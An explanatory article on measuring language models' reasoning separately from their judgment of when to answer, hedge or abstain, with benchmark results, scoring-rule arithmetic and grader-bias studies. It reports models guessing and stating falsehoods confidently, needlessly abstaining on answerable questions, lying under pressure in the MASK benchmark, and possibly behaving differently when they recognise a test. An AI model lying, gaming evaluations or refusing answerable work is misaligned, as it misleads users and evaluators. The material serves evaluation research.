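# Measuring a language model's reasoning apart from its judgment of when a conclusion is warranted

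## What reasoning competence and epistemic judgment are

*Reasoning competence* is how often a language model reaches the right answer when an answer exists and the model must give one. *Epistemic judgment* is how well the model identifies which of its own conclusions are warranted, and answers, hedges or abstains accordingly. Anyone who relies on a model needs both, because a high rate of right answers is of limited use when nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones. But most benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare models, combine the two in a single score.

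A language model can reason well enough to find that a problem lacks necessary information and still show poor epistemic judgment by answering it anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculus problem with four possible answers, about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The benchmark removes everything before the final question, including the ladder's length and the speed of its foot, to test whether models detect the gap. One model tested, s1.1 32B, is a reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before its answer. In that working, it noted that the problem never gave the ladder's length. It then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, tried to reason backwards from the four options, and answered 6√2 metres per second, option B, without any caveat.

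On questions that do have answers, this model was among the three most accurate of the twenty that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. Option B may match the answer key of the original exercise, but choosing it would still be unwarranted, because the question as the model received it gave no reason to prefer B to the other three options. Someone with the same mathematical ability and better judgment would have asked how long the ladder was and how fast its foot was moving.

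### Four combinations

A model can be strong or weak in each ability, which gives four combinations. The clearest named examples come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* put 6,000 specialist questions to 36 models and told them that abstaining was better than answering wrongly. It reports the share of questions each model got right and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

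| Competence | Judgment | What a user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | Many right answers, and an admission of ignorance on a good part of the rest | Claude 4.1 Opus: 36% right, one of the lowest hallucination rates |
| Strong | Weak | Many right answers, mixed with errors that look just like them | GPT-5 (high): 39% right, hallucination rate 81% |
| Weak | Strong | Few right answers, and an admission of ignorance on most of the rest | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 16% right, hallucination rate 26% |
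| Weak | Weak | Few right answers and a great many errors | gpt-oss-120b (high): about as accurate as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with a higher hallucination rate |

"Strong" and "weak" here are relative to the models of late 2025 on this one set of questions. The table also groups models differently from Jackson and colleagues, who plot accuracy against a net score, right answers minus wrong ones. Because the net score rises with accuracy regardless of the model's judgment, Grok 4 falls in their more reliable group despite a hallucination rate of 64%.

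Recalling a fact is not reasoning, so the left-hand column stands in for competence only loosely. The models could also abstain, so their accuracy is not *forced accuracy*, the share of questions a model answers correctly when abstaining is not allowed. A model that often abstains skips some questions it would have got right, so the 16% for Claude 4.5 Haiku probably understates what it could do. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report averages over a mix of questions that includes mathematics and science, and there too the more accurate model was worse at abstaining when it should. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 70% of answerable questions correctly and abstained on 66% of those that called for it, while a version of Llama that had undergone DeepSeek's reasoning training answered 81% correctly and abstained on 46%.

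Newer models have not closed the gap between the two abilities. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised question set. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score was only 46, which implies wrong answers on about 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a ranking by accuracy would hide this trade-off. Judgment can also improve without a loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

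### Confidence, and acting on it

A model's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct, which the model may state or an evaluator may infer. Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how good that confidence is. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers, so 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks a model's right answers above its wrong ones.

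Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 errors. The second assigns 99% to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, since discarding every answer below 97% leaves exactly the 70 right ones, but it is poorly calibrated, since all 30 answers given 95% confidence are wrong. The second model is usually easier to repair, because an evaluator with a record of its past answers can learn how often its 95% answers are right and adjust the confidence to match. Adjusting the first model's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same value.

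Both properties are useful only if they affect the model's behaviour. *Abstention* is declining to give a definite answer because the evidence or the model's knowledge does not support one. It includes saying "I don't know", asking for the missing fact, and pointing out that the question rests on a mistake. The model in the ladder example expressed doubt in its working but still gave a definite answer. Grading only the final answer would miss that doubt, while grading only the working for signs of uncertainty would give the model undeserved credit.

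Frequent abstention doesn't prove good judgment either, because judgment shows in which questions a model declines. *Coverage*, the share of questions a model chooses to answer, can fall because the model is declining the right questions or because it is declining everything difficult. *Over-abstention* is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined all 6,000 of their questions would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36.

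Engineers worked on that choice long before there were language models. Chow (1957), writing on machines that read characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, so a designer could plan for the machine to decline to classify a character. His 1970 analysis is the usual starting point for later work. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits it with the cost-based model of a classifier that may abstain, which aims to minimize expected loss. Under this model, the classifier rejects an input when the probability that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. If an error is ten times as bad as a rejection, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

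Chow's rule needs trustworthy probabilities, and it was not obvious that a language model could supply any. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, is the standard early reference. According to Kirichenko and colleagues' summary, the right prompt can get a model to give a probability that its answer is correct, and that probability becomes better calibrated as models grow. The finding is historical, since it predates today's reasoning models, but it lent credibility to the idea that a language model carries usable information about its own reliability. Whether a model uses that information unprompted when deciding how to answer is a separate question, as the ladder shows.

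### Not knowing an answer, and there being none to know

In Chow's setting, the task was to identify characters on a page, so a right answer always existed. A question put to a language model may not have one, and the model may have reason to abstain in two different situations.

Sometimes the answer exists but the model lacks it. Jackson and colleagues ask for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, which a model either knows or doesn't. In other cases the question itself is at fault. An *unanswerable question* is one with no warranted definite answer, for example because a needed fact is missing or a premise is false. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A 4-kilogram dog would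 need 20 milligrams and a 40-kilogram dog would need 200. The arithmetic is easy, but the model can't calculate the dose without the weight, so it should ask for it.

The user could supply a missing fact of this kind. Other questions are unanswerable even with more detail, such as which country will host the Olympics in 2050, because nobody knows yet. Still others rest on an error, such as asking when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. OLMo 7B, a small open model, replied that he began it in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

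The distinction changes which abstentions an evaluator should count as correct. When the dog's weight is missing, every model should abstain, so the evaluator can label the question unanswerable before testing any model. Forced accuracy can't be measured on such a question because it has no right answer. On the coal coke question, whether abstaining is correct depends on the model. A model that declines has over-abstained if it would have answered 24.8, but has abstained correctly if it would have answered 28.0. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator also has to find out what the model would say when forced to answer.

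The skills involved may differ too. Spotting a missing weight mostly takes careful reading of the question, whereas doubting a half-remembered figure requires some ability to tell how well one knows it. There is no reason to assume that a model good at one will be good at the other, and a test of only one does not measure the other.

Some questions are hard to classify as answerable or unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues treat a question about recent events as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the models' training cutoff. People can look up the current answer, but the model has no warrant for the one it learned. The same question can be answerable for a model trained this year but not for one trained two years ago, so evaluators have to redo the labels as models change.

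### Refusals, lies and the word "believe"

A model may decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. For example, it might be able to give the complete synthesis of a nerve agent and still refuse. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on benchmark reform, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes epistemic abstention, which occurs when confidence falls below a threshold, from safety refusal, which occurs when a policy rules out the response the model would otherwise give. He wants safety benchmarks to score refusals because they would confound a measure of capability. Confusing the two can seriously distort results in subjects such as biology and computer security, where hard questions and forbidden ones overlap. If an evaluator counts every refusal there as an abstention, a model with a strict policy will seem good at recognizing its limits. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a set of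 safety prompts from their collection for this reason.

Honesty is harder to separate from judgment, because both concern the relation between what a model says and what it has grounds to say. Being honest means saying what one believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this definition to build a test with 1,500 examples. They asked the model about each fact neutrally several times and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also put the model in a situation that gave it a motive to misstate the fact. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the model's belief, and a belief as inaccurate if it contradicted the facts, so a model can fail on either count without failing on the other.

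In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Among the ten models whose figures they list, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because another language model did the marking, and the automated results agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 150. An error of that size could shift a model a few places in the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain why one correlation is positive and the other negative.

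Tests of honesty such as MASK do not measure epistemic judgment. A model that sincerely states a falsehood with 99% confidence is honest but has poor judgment. A model can also have sound judgment and lie, as when it correctly believes a claim is false but asserts it because a user wants a flattering press release. When a model's answers to a neutral question vary each time it is asked, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief and do not count a lie. These are the cases in which a model most needs judgment. A test of judgment should also ask its questions neutrally, because if a prompt gives the model a motive to sound certain, the result will partly reflect dishonesty.

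Lastly, how well a model grasps the words "know" and "believe" shows how well it understands people, and only indirectly how well it assesses its own answers. James Zou and colleagues at Stanford tested this grasp in 24 models with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. If a model is told that the user believes humans use only 10% of their brains, and is then asked what fraction the user believes is in use, it tends to correct the science instead of reporting the belief, as Zou explains in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, but only 1.6% less likely when the question attributed the belief to someone else. So the newer models seem to understand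 the word "believe" well enough, but to fail because they tend to correct the user. A model with that fault could still rank its own answers very well.

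## Checking what a benchmark's scoring rewards

An evaluator who wants to study judgment with a benchmark should first work out which behaviour its scoring rule favours. The evaluator can use the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention to calculate whether a model with a given chance of being right should answer or abstain to maximise its score. If the model should always guess, it gains nothing by abstaining when a conclusion isn't warranted, and its score won't reflect good judgment.

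With the same knowledge, a model should guess under some scoring rules and abstain under others. Suppose it gives its best guess a 30% chance of being right. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so guessing scores 0.3 on average, abstaining scores 0, and the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model should abstain. It should also abstain if a wrong answer scores 0 but abstaining scores 0.5, because 0.5 is more than 0.3.

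### The guessing argument

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. The expected score of a guess is *p*, the probability that it is right, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above 0.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a slightly stronger version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. If a question has a finite list of plausible answers and the grader accepts at least one of them, then at least one answer has a nonzero chance of being accepted, and giving it scores higher on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, notes that web search doesn't change this, because right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess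 whenever the search fails to settle the question. Three of the 2026 paper's four authors work or worked at OpenAI.

An *error penalty*, L, does alter it. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose best answer has probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*)L

by giving it. Answering pays when this is above 0. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only when

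*p* > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, t. The table lists t for four penalties, with the average score for answering at two confidence levels.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Average score if 30% sure | Average score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

This is Chow's rule in different units. An error ten times as bad as a rejection corresponds to L = 9, because L measures only how much worse the error is than the rejection. The wording suggested in the 2025 preprint needs one correction before it is copied. It pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the preprint's formula, L = t/(1 − t), gives 3.

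Some tests reward abstaining instead of penalising errors, which creates the same incentive. For any three scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when *p* is above (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong). Giving 0.75 points for an abstention and nothing for an error therefore sets the same threshold as L = 3. Ravikumar points out that this threshold completely determines how a scoring rule ranks models, provided that an abstention scores less than a right answer and no less than a wrong one. An audit can therefore summarise a benchmark's scoring rule by its threshold.

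Multiple-choice tests also need a check that the penalty for wrong answers is large enough to discourage guessing. With four options and one point for a correct answer, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so it gains points on average unless the penalty is at least a third of a point. Even at exactly a third, a model that can rule out one option raises its expected score by guessing among the rest. Designers of human exams have long dealt with this problem. According to Kalai and colleagues' preprint, India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use or have used penalties for errors or an equivalent credit for blanks, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE, with the rule given in the instructions to candidates.

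### What popular benchmarks reward

Five of the best-known benchmarks give the same result.

| Benchmark | What earns the point | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | Choosing the keyed option out of four | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level questions | Choosing the keyed option | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K, mathematical word problems | Giving the exact number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
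| SWE-bench, 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Writing a patch that passes the tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Choosing the keyed option or giving an equivalent answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is 0 for all five, so a model should answer however unsure it is. On SWE-bench, an incorrect patch scores the same as a message explaining that the model couldn't find the bug, although a software team would much rather receive the message.

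Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error for each model's stated confidence. This is useful, but it doesn't change the incentive created by the headline accuracy score, and it can't replace a count of false answers. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the largest possible error.

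To see how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in mid-2025. Two were collections of existing tests: Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stopped updating that year. The other two were the leaderboards of SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Of the ten distinct evaluations on these leaderboards, nine had a main metric that graded answers strictly as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

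The exception, WildBench, may be worse. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The instructions assign a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, which may include factual errors and hallucinations. A grader following them literally could give "I don't know" a 4 and a plausible invention a 5. The confidence threshold for answering would then be below zero, so a model would score higher by answering even when its answer was certain to be wrong.

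Kalai and colleagues chose only ten leaderboards, and chose them for their influence, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. They mention one counterexample, BBQ, a test of social bias on another HELM leaderboard, which includes many questions whose keyed answer is that nobody can tell. But Ravikumar looked at four older benchmarks outside the ten, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, and found that none of them gives credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues' ties to OpenAI matter less here than they would for an experiment, because the scoring rules are public. Still, one of OpenAI's newer models looks much better under the scoring that the paper recommends.

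### Rescoring o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

That model is GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares it, under the name gpt-5-thinking-mini, with the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's percentages. The last two are scores calculated from those percentages with a penalty for errors, in points per 100 questions.

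| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |
| A program that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than the other model's, but it answered about twice as many questions, and nearly all of the extra answers were wrong. A penalty of only 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would make the two models tie, and any larger penalty would reverse their order.

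Neither model is reliable, though. Both score below zero at L = 1, which is worse than a program that never answers. A model breaks even when the penalty equals its number of right answers divided by its number of wrong ones, which is 0.85 for GPT-5-mini and 0.32 for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, but it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

This pair is not unusual. Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o came second on accuracy, with 38% right, but sixth at L = 1, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5% right and abstained on 75%. At L = 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first with 6% right. All eight models scored below zero at both penalties. A penalised score therefore mixes competence with judgment too, and a heavy penalty can put a model that answers very few questions correctly at the top. Recording the three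 shares separately avoids this problem because readers can then apply the penalty that suits their use.

### When accuracy is a fair measure

Accuracy is arguably not meant to measure judgment. An exam that tells candidates to answer every question is a reasonable test of what they know, and nobody calls them dishonest for guessing. The same reasoning applies to a model if it is told to always give its best guess. Its accuracy is then its forced accuracy, which is the measure of competence an evaluator wants.

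Most benchmarks don't specify what their scoring rewards. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, first without mentioning scoring and then telling the models that abstaining earned nothing and that they should make their best guess.

| Model | Guessing declared? | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | No | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
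| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With guessing undeclared, o4-mini was the more accurate by 4.6 points. Once both models knew the rule, GPT-5-mini was ahead by 1.6. Neither difference is likely to be chance. The undeclared test had understated GPT-5-mini's knowledge because the model was abstaining, while o4-mini had been guessing all along. (GPT-5-mini's undeclared accuracy is also six points below the figure on OpenAI's page. A difference that large between two runs is a reason not to make much of the two-point gap there, but the gap of about 50 points at L = 1 appears in both.)

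The two runs also suggest that most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions were sound. Declaring the rule led it to answer another 61.7% of the questions and raised its accuracy by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its answers when it chose which questions to attempt. The 9% estimate assumes that the instruction didn't much change its answers to questions it already attempted, which can't be confirmed from the totals alone.

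The fourth item in an evaluator's audit should therefore be whether the model has been told the scoring rule. Accuracy is a fair measure of competence if the model has been told that it may guess. Otherwise, the score depends partly on whether the model treats the question as an exam and guesses when unsure.

Another objection is that test scoring does no harm, because a model could guess in tests and still abstain in ordinary use. In the same experiment, GPT-5-mini did switch when it was told the scoring rule. But o4-mini answered 97% of the questions with no such instruction, and a bare SimpleQA question looks much like something a user might type. If a model did learn to recognise tests and guess only there, its users would be better off, but evaluators would still need to measure directly how often it abstains in use, because the test would be a poor guide to that.

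### Wrong answer keys

The calculations so far assume that the answer key is right. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. Fourteen experts re-examined 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. They checked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the key listed that option. Weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the questions checked contained an error, and about three in ten had the wrong answer in the key.

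Some of these errors cause models to lose points for good judgment. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. A model scores 0 if it points out that the equation is missing, but has a fair chance of scoring 1 if it ignores the problem and picks a letter. Like the ladder question with no length, this question lacks needed information, but here the benchmark's creators didn't notice. Professional law questions assume American law without saying so, and a model that asked which country's law applies would also score 0.

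Errors in an answer key can reward a model for memorising it. In most of the seven subjects with the most errors, models did worse on the faulty questions, as expected, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well as on the others, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen these questions, with their faulty answers, during training.

Where errors are common, they can greatly affect how models compare. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full set of virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors. On those questions, Llama 3.1 405B's ranking rose from eighth of the ten to joint first. The effect is smaller for MMLU as a whole, since most subjects have far fewer errors.

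Wrong answer keys do more damage when scoring penalizes errors. Suppose a model knows the true answer to every virology question, but 30% of the keys are wrong. Under right-or-wrong scoring it still averages 0.7 points. At L = 3 it averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it would score higher by skipping the subject. Even an error rate of 6.49%, if every error went against the model, would reduce a perfect score of 1 to about 0.35 at L = 9. Ravikumar therefore treats clean labels as a precondition for scoring abstention and recommends MMLU-Redux, the re-examined questions that Gema and colleagues published.

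### How graders treat hedged answers

Many tests have no fixed answer key, or have one that leaves room for interpretation, so a person or another language model grades the answers. The grader can mark down a correct answer for sounding unsure. This is a separate problem from how many points an abstention earns, because the model has given an answer and only its wording differs from that of a confident one.

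*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) presents *EMBER*, a test that isolates the effect of wording on model graders. The researchers took 2,000 answers that people had already marked right or wrong and made a version of each with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". They then asked five language models to mark both versions against a reference answer. The table shows how often each grader accepted GPT-4 answers that people had marked right.

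| Grader | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the five marked hedged answers down, two of them severely. But some of the hedges were strong. One answer opens with "cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gives one, which a strict grader could reasonably count as an abstention. So part of the drop may reflect an unclear rule about what counts as answering.

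The bias was also large when a grader had to choose between two answers. Llama 3 70B, which had been fairly steady when given a reference answer, preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it preferred them in only 22.8%. These graders date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better, but an evaluator would need to check.

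Human graders in the same study showed almost no bias. Nine people marked 100 answers in plain, confident and hedged versions, with three people marking each version. They agreed with the established labels 87.3% of the time for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, probably because they had a reference answer to check against. People who say which of two answers they prefer usually don't have one, and Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that the human preference data used to train chatbots was biased against expressions of uncertainty.

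That preference may be understandable, because a hedge makes an answer less convenient. In a trivia game on the capitals of little-known countries, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, such as "I'm certain", and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that leaves out its doubts will therefore mislead people about as much as one that claims to be sure.

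The bias carries over into reward models, which developers train on human preferences and then use to score a chatbot's answers during training. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers with a hedge. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The preference for unhedged wrong answers is more worrying than the drop in accuracy, because a hedge is most useful when the answer is wrong.

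An evaluator can guard against this bias by having one grader check the content with the hedges removed and another record how much doubt the original wording expressed. To test whether a grader has the bias, the evaluator can have them mark a sample of answers in both plain and hedged versions.

### How scores affect the models

Scoring rules influence how models are developed in two main ways. The first is selection, in which developers compare many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens at every stage, including the choice of data, architecture and training method. A technique that makes a model abstain when unsure will usually lose some lucky guesses, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will tend to reject it. Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on four leading models, and such a developer would have rejected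 it for this reason.

The second, more direct route is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes its more successful responses more likely. Developers also use questions with checkable answers for this, including those in GSM8K. In the common method that Ravikumar describes, training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above the average, so they become more likely. The abstention and the errors are all 0.25 below it, so they become less likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and nothing changes. An abstention always gets the lowest possible score, so it can never be above the average and training never makes it more likely.

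Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing and show that such scoring is widespread. They don't measure how much less a model would guess if its developer had scored it differently, so it is unclear how much of the guessing in today's models this incentive explains. A convincing test would train two copies of a model identically except for the scoring rule, then compare how they abstain on new questions.

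There is also evidence that developers don't pursue accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, and published the comparison to make that point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all improved abstention through later training while the benchmarks stayed the same, which Ravikumar considers the strongest objection to his own case for reform. He conjectures in reply that such training helps mainly where a model already detects its uncertainty. It is reasonable to conclude that accuracy-based scoring encourages models to guess, but that developers can work against this.

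False answers come from pretraining as well as from scoring. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and this produces errors even if the text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The share of these facts that a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The proof uses an old statistical result that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates how much is still unseen, and a model can only guess at a birthday it has never seen. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match those of its training text, as pretraining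 encourages. It doesn't apply to a finished model that has since learned to say "I don't know".

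## Choosing questions, including some that should not be answered

A test of judgment needs some unanswerable questions. Answerable ones can show whether a model doubts its own knowledge, but not whether it would notice that a question is missing a necessary fact. The test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a program that replies "I don't know" every time would get full marks.

*LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests how well models answer questions from supplied documents, illustrates the second problem. When the documents contradicted each other, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the contradiction and abstained every time. But it also abstained on 26% of the questions whose documents contained enough information, compared with 8% for Qwen3-235B Instruct. Testing it only on contradictory documents would not have revealed these unnecessary abstentions.

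### Why pairs work best

Answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources tend to differ in subject, length and difficulty, any of which could affect how often a model abstains. An evaluator can avoid this by using two versions of the same problem, one complete and one missing a fact needed for the answer. A model with good judgment answers the complete version and abstains on the other. A model that abstains at random half the time, and is right whenever it answers, would abstain on half of the incomplete problems but handle both versions correctly in only a quarter of the pairs.

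*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) used pairs of multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. One version of each question included the right answer among the options, and the other replaced it with another wrong one. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 74% of the questions without a right option and 63% of those with one. The first figure alone would overstate its judgment, since removing the right answer raised its abstention rate by only 11 points. The average rise across eight models was 5 points, and only Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear change. The models differed mostly in how willing they were to answer at all. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, abstained on 0.2% of the questions that included the right option.

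Some of Astra's 63% may have been sound, and only forced answers to the same questions would settle how much of it was over-abstention.

### Building AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, which researchers at Meta released in June 2025, has a method of choosing questions that is useful to copy. Kirichenko and colleagues searched for papers on abstention and uncertainty in language models and shortlisted 82 datasets. They reviewed each one and kept those where abstaining was the right response to at least some questions. They also added datasets they had made or adapted for mathematics and science, bringing the benchmark to 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. They sorted the unanswerable questions by the reason to abstain. The last column below shows how often one small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, abstained on each kind.

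| Reason to abstain | Example | Llama 3.1 8B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When is *Game of Thrones* coming to Netflix? | 53% |
| The answer may have changed since training | What is the audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power*? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? | 73% |
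| Missing context | What does the university hold every February? (The passage doesn't mention February.) | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? (The user names no team.) | 82% |

For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues made their own pairs from GSM8K, GPQA and three mathematical subjects in MMLU. They used a text-matching rule to find problems that give some context before the final question, then kept each original and added a copy without the context. The problem below is made up in the style of GSM8K. Its first two rows form a pair like those in GSM8K-Abstain, and the third is a subtler alternative.

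| Version | Text | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker makes 60 rolls and sells them in bags of 5 at $4 a bag. How much money does she take if she sells every bag? | $48 |
| All context deleted | How much money does she take if she sells every bag? | Abstain |
| One fact deleted | A baker makes 60 rolls and sells them in bags of 5. How much money does she take if she sells every bag? | Abstain, or ask the price |

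Deleting all the context takes little work and reliably makes most numerical problems unanswerable. But it makes the gap obvious, since nothing explains who "she" is. In the third version, a model has to work out that the answer depends on the price to detect the gap. GSM8K-Abstain does seem to be easy, since Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of its incomplete problems and OpenAI's o1 on about 95%.

### Grading the replies

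*Abstention recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. *Abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 15 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60% and its precision is 60/75, or 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because most models had close to 100% precision on most datasets.

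Precision also depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the same test had 300 answerable questions and the model still abstained on 15% of them, its precision would fall to 57% without any change in its behaviour. The abstention rate on answerable questions is easier to compare across tests.

Models reply in free text, so a person or a program has to decide which replies are abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge. Their definition of abstention includes replies that set out several views without choosing one. To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 300 replies by hand, used half of them to refine it and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. Because the test used only 150 replies, the true figure could be anywhere from about 83% to 93% from sampling error alone.

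The judge identified 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were real. Together with the 88%, these figures imply that it also misclassified about 9% of definite answers as abstentions. Such errors make the differences between models look smaller. If a model abstains on 80 of 100 unanswerable questions, the judge should count about 66 of those abstentions plus 2 of the 20 definite answers, giving a measured recall of 68%. For a model that abstains on 60, the measured recall would be about 53%. The two models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15.

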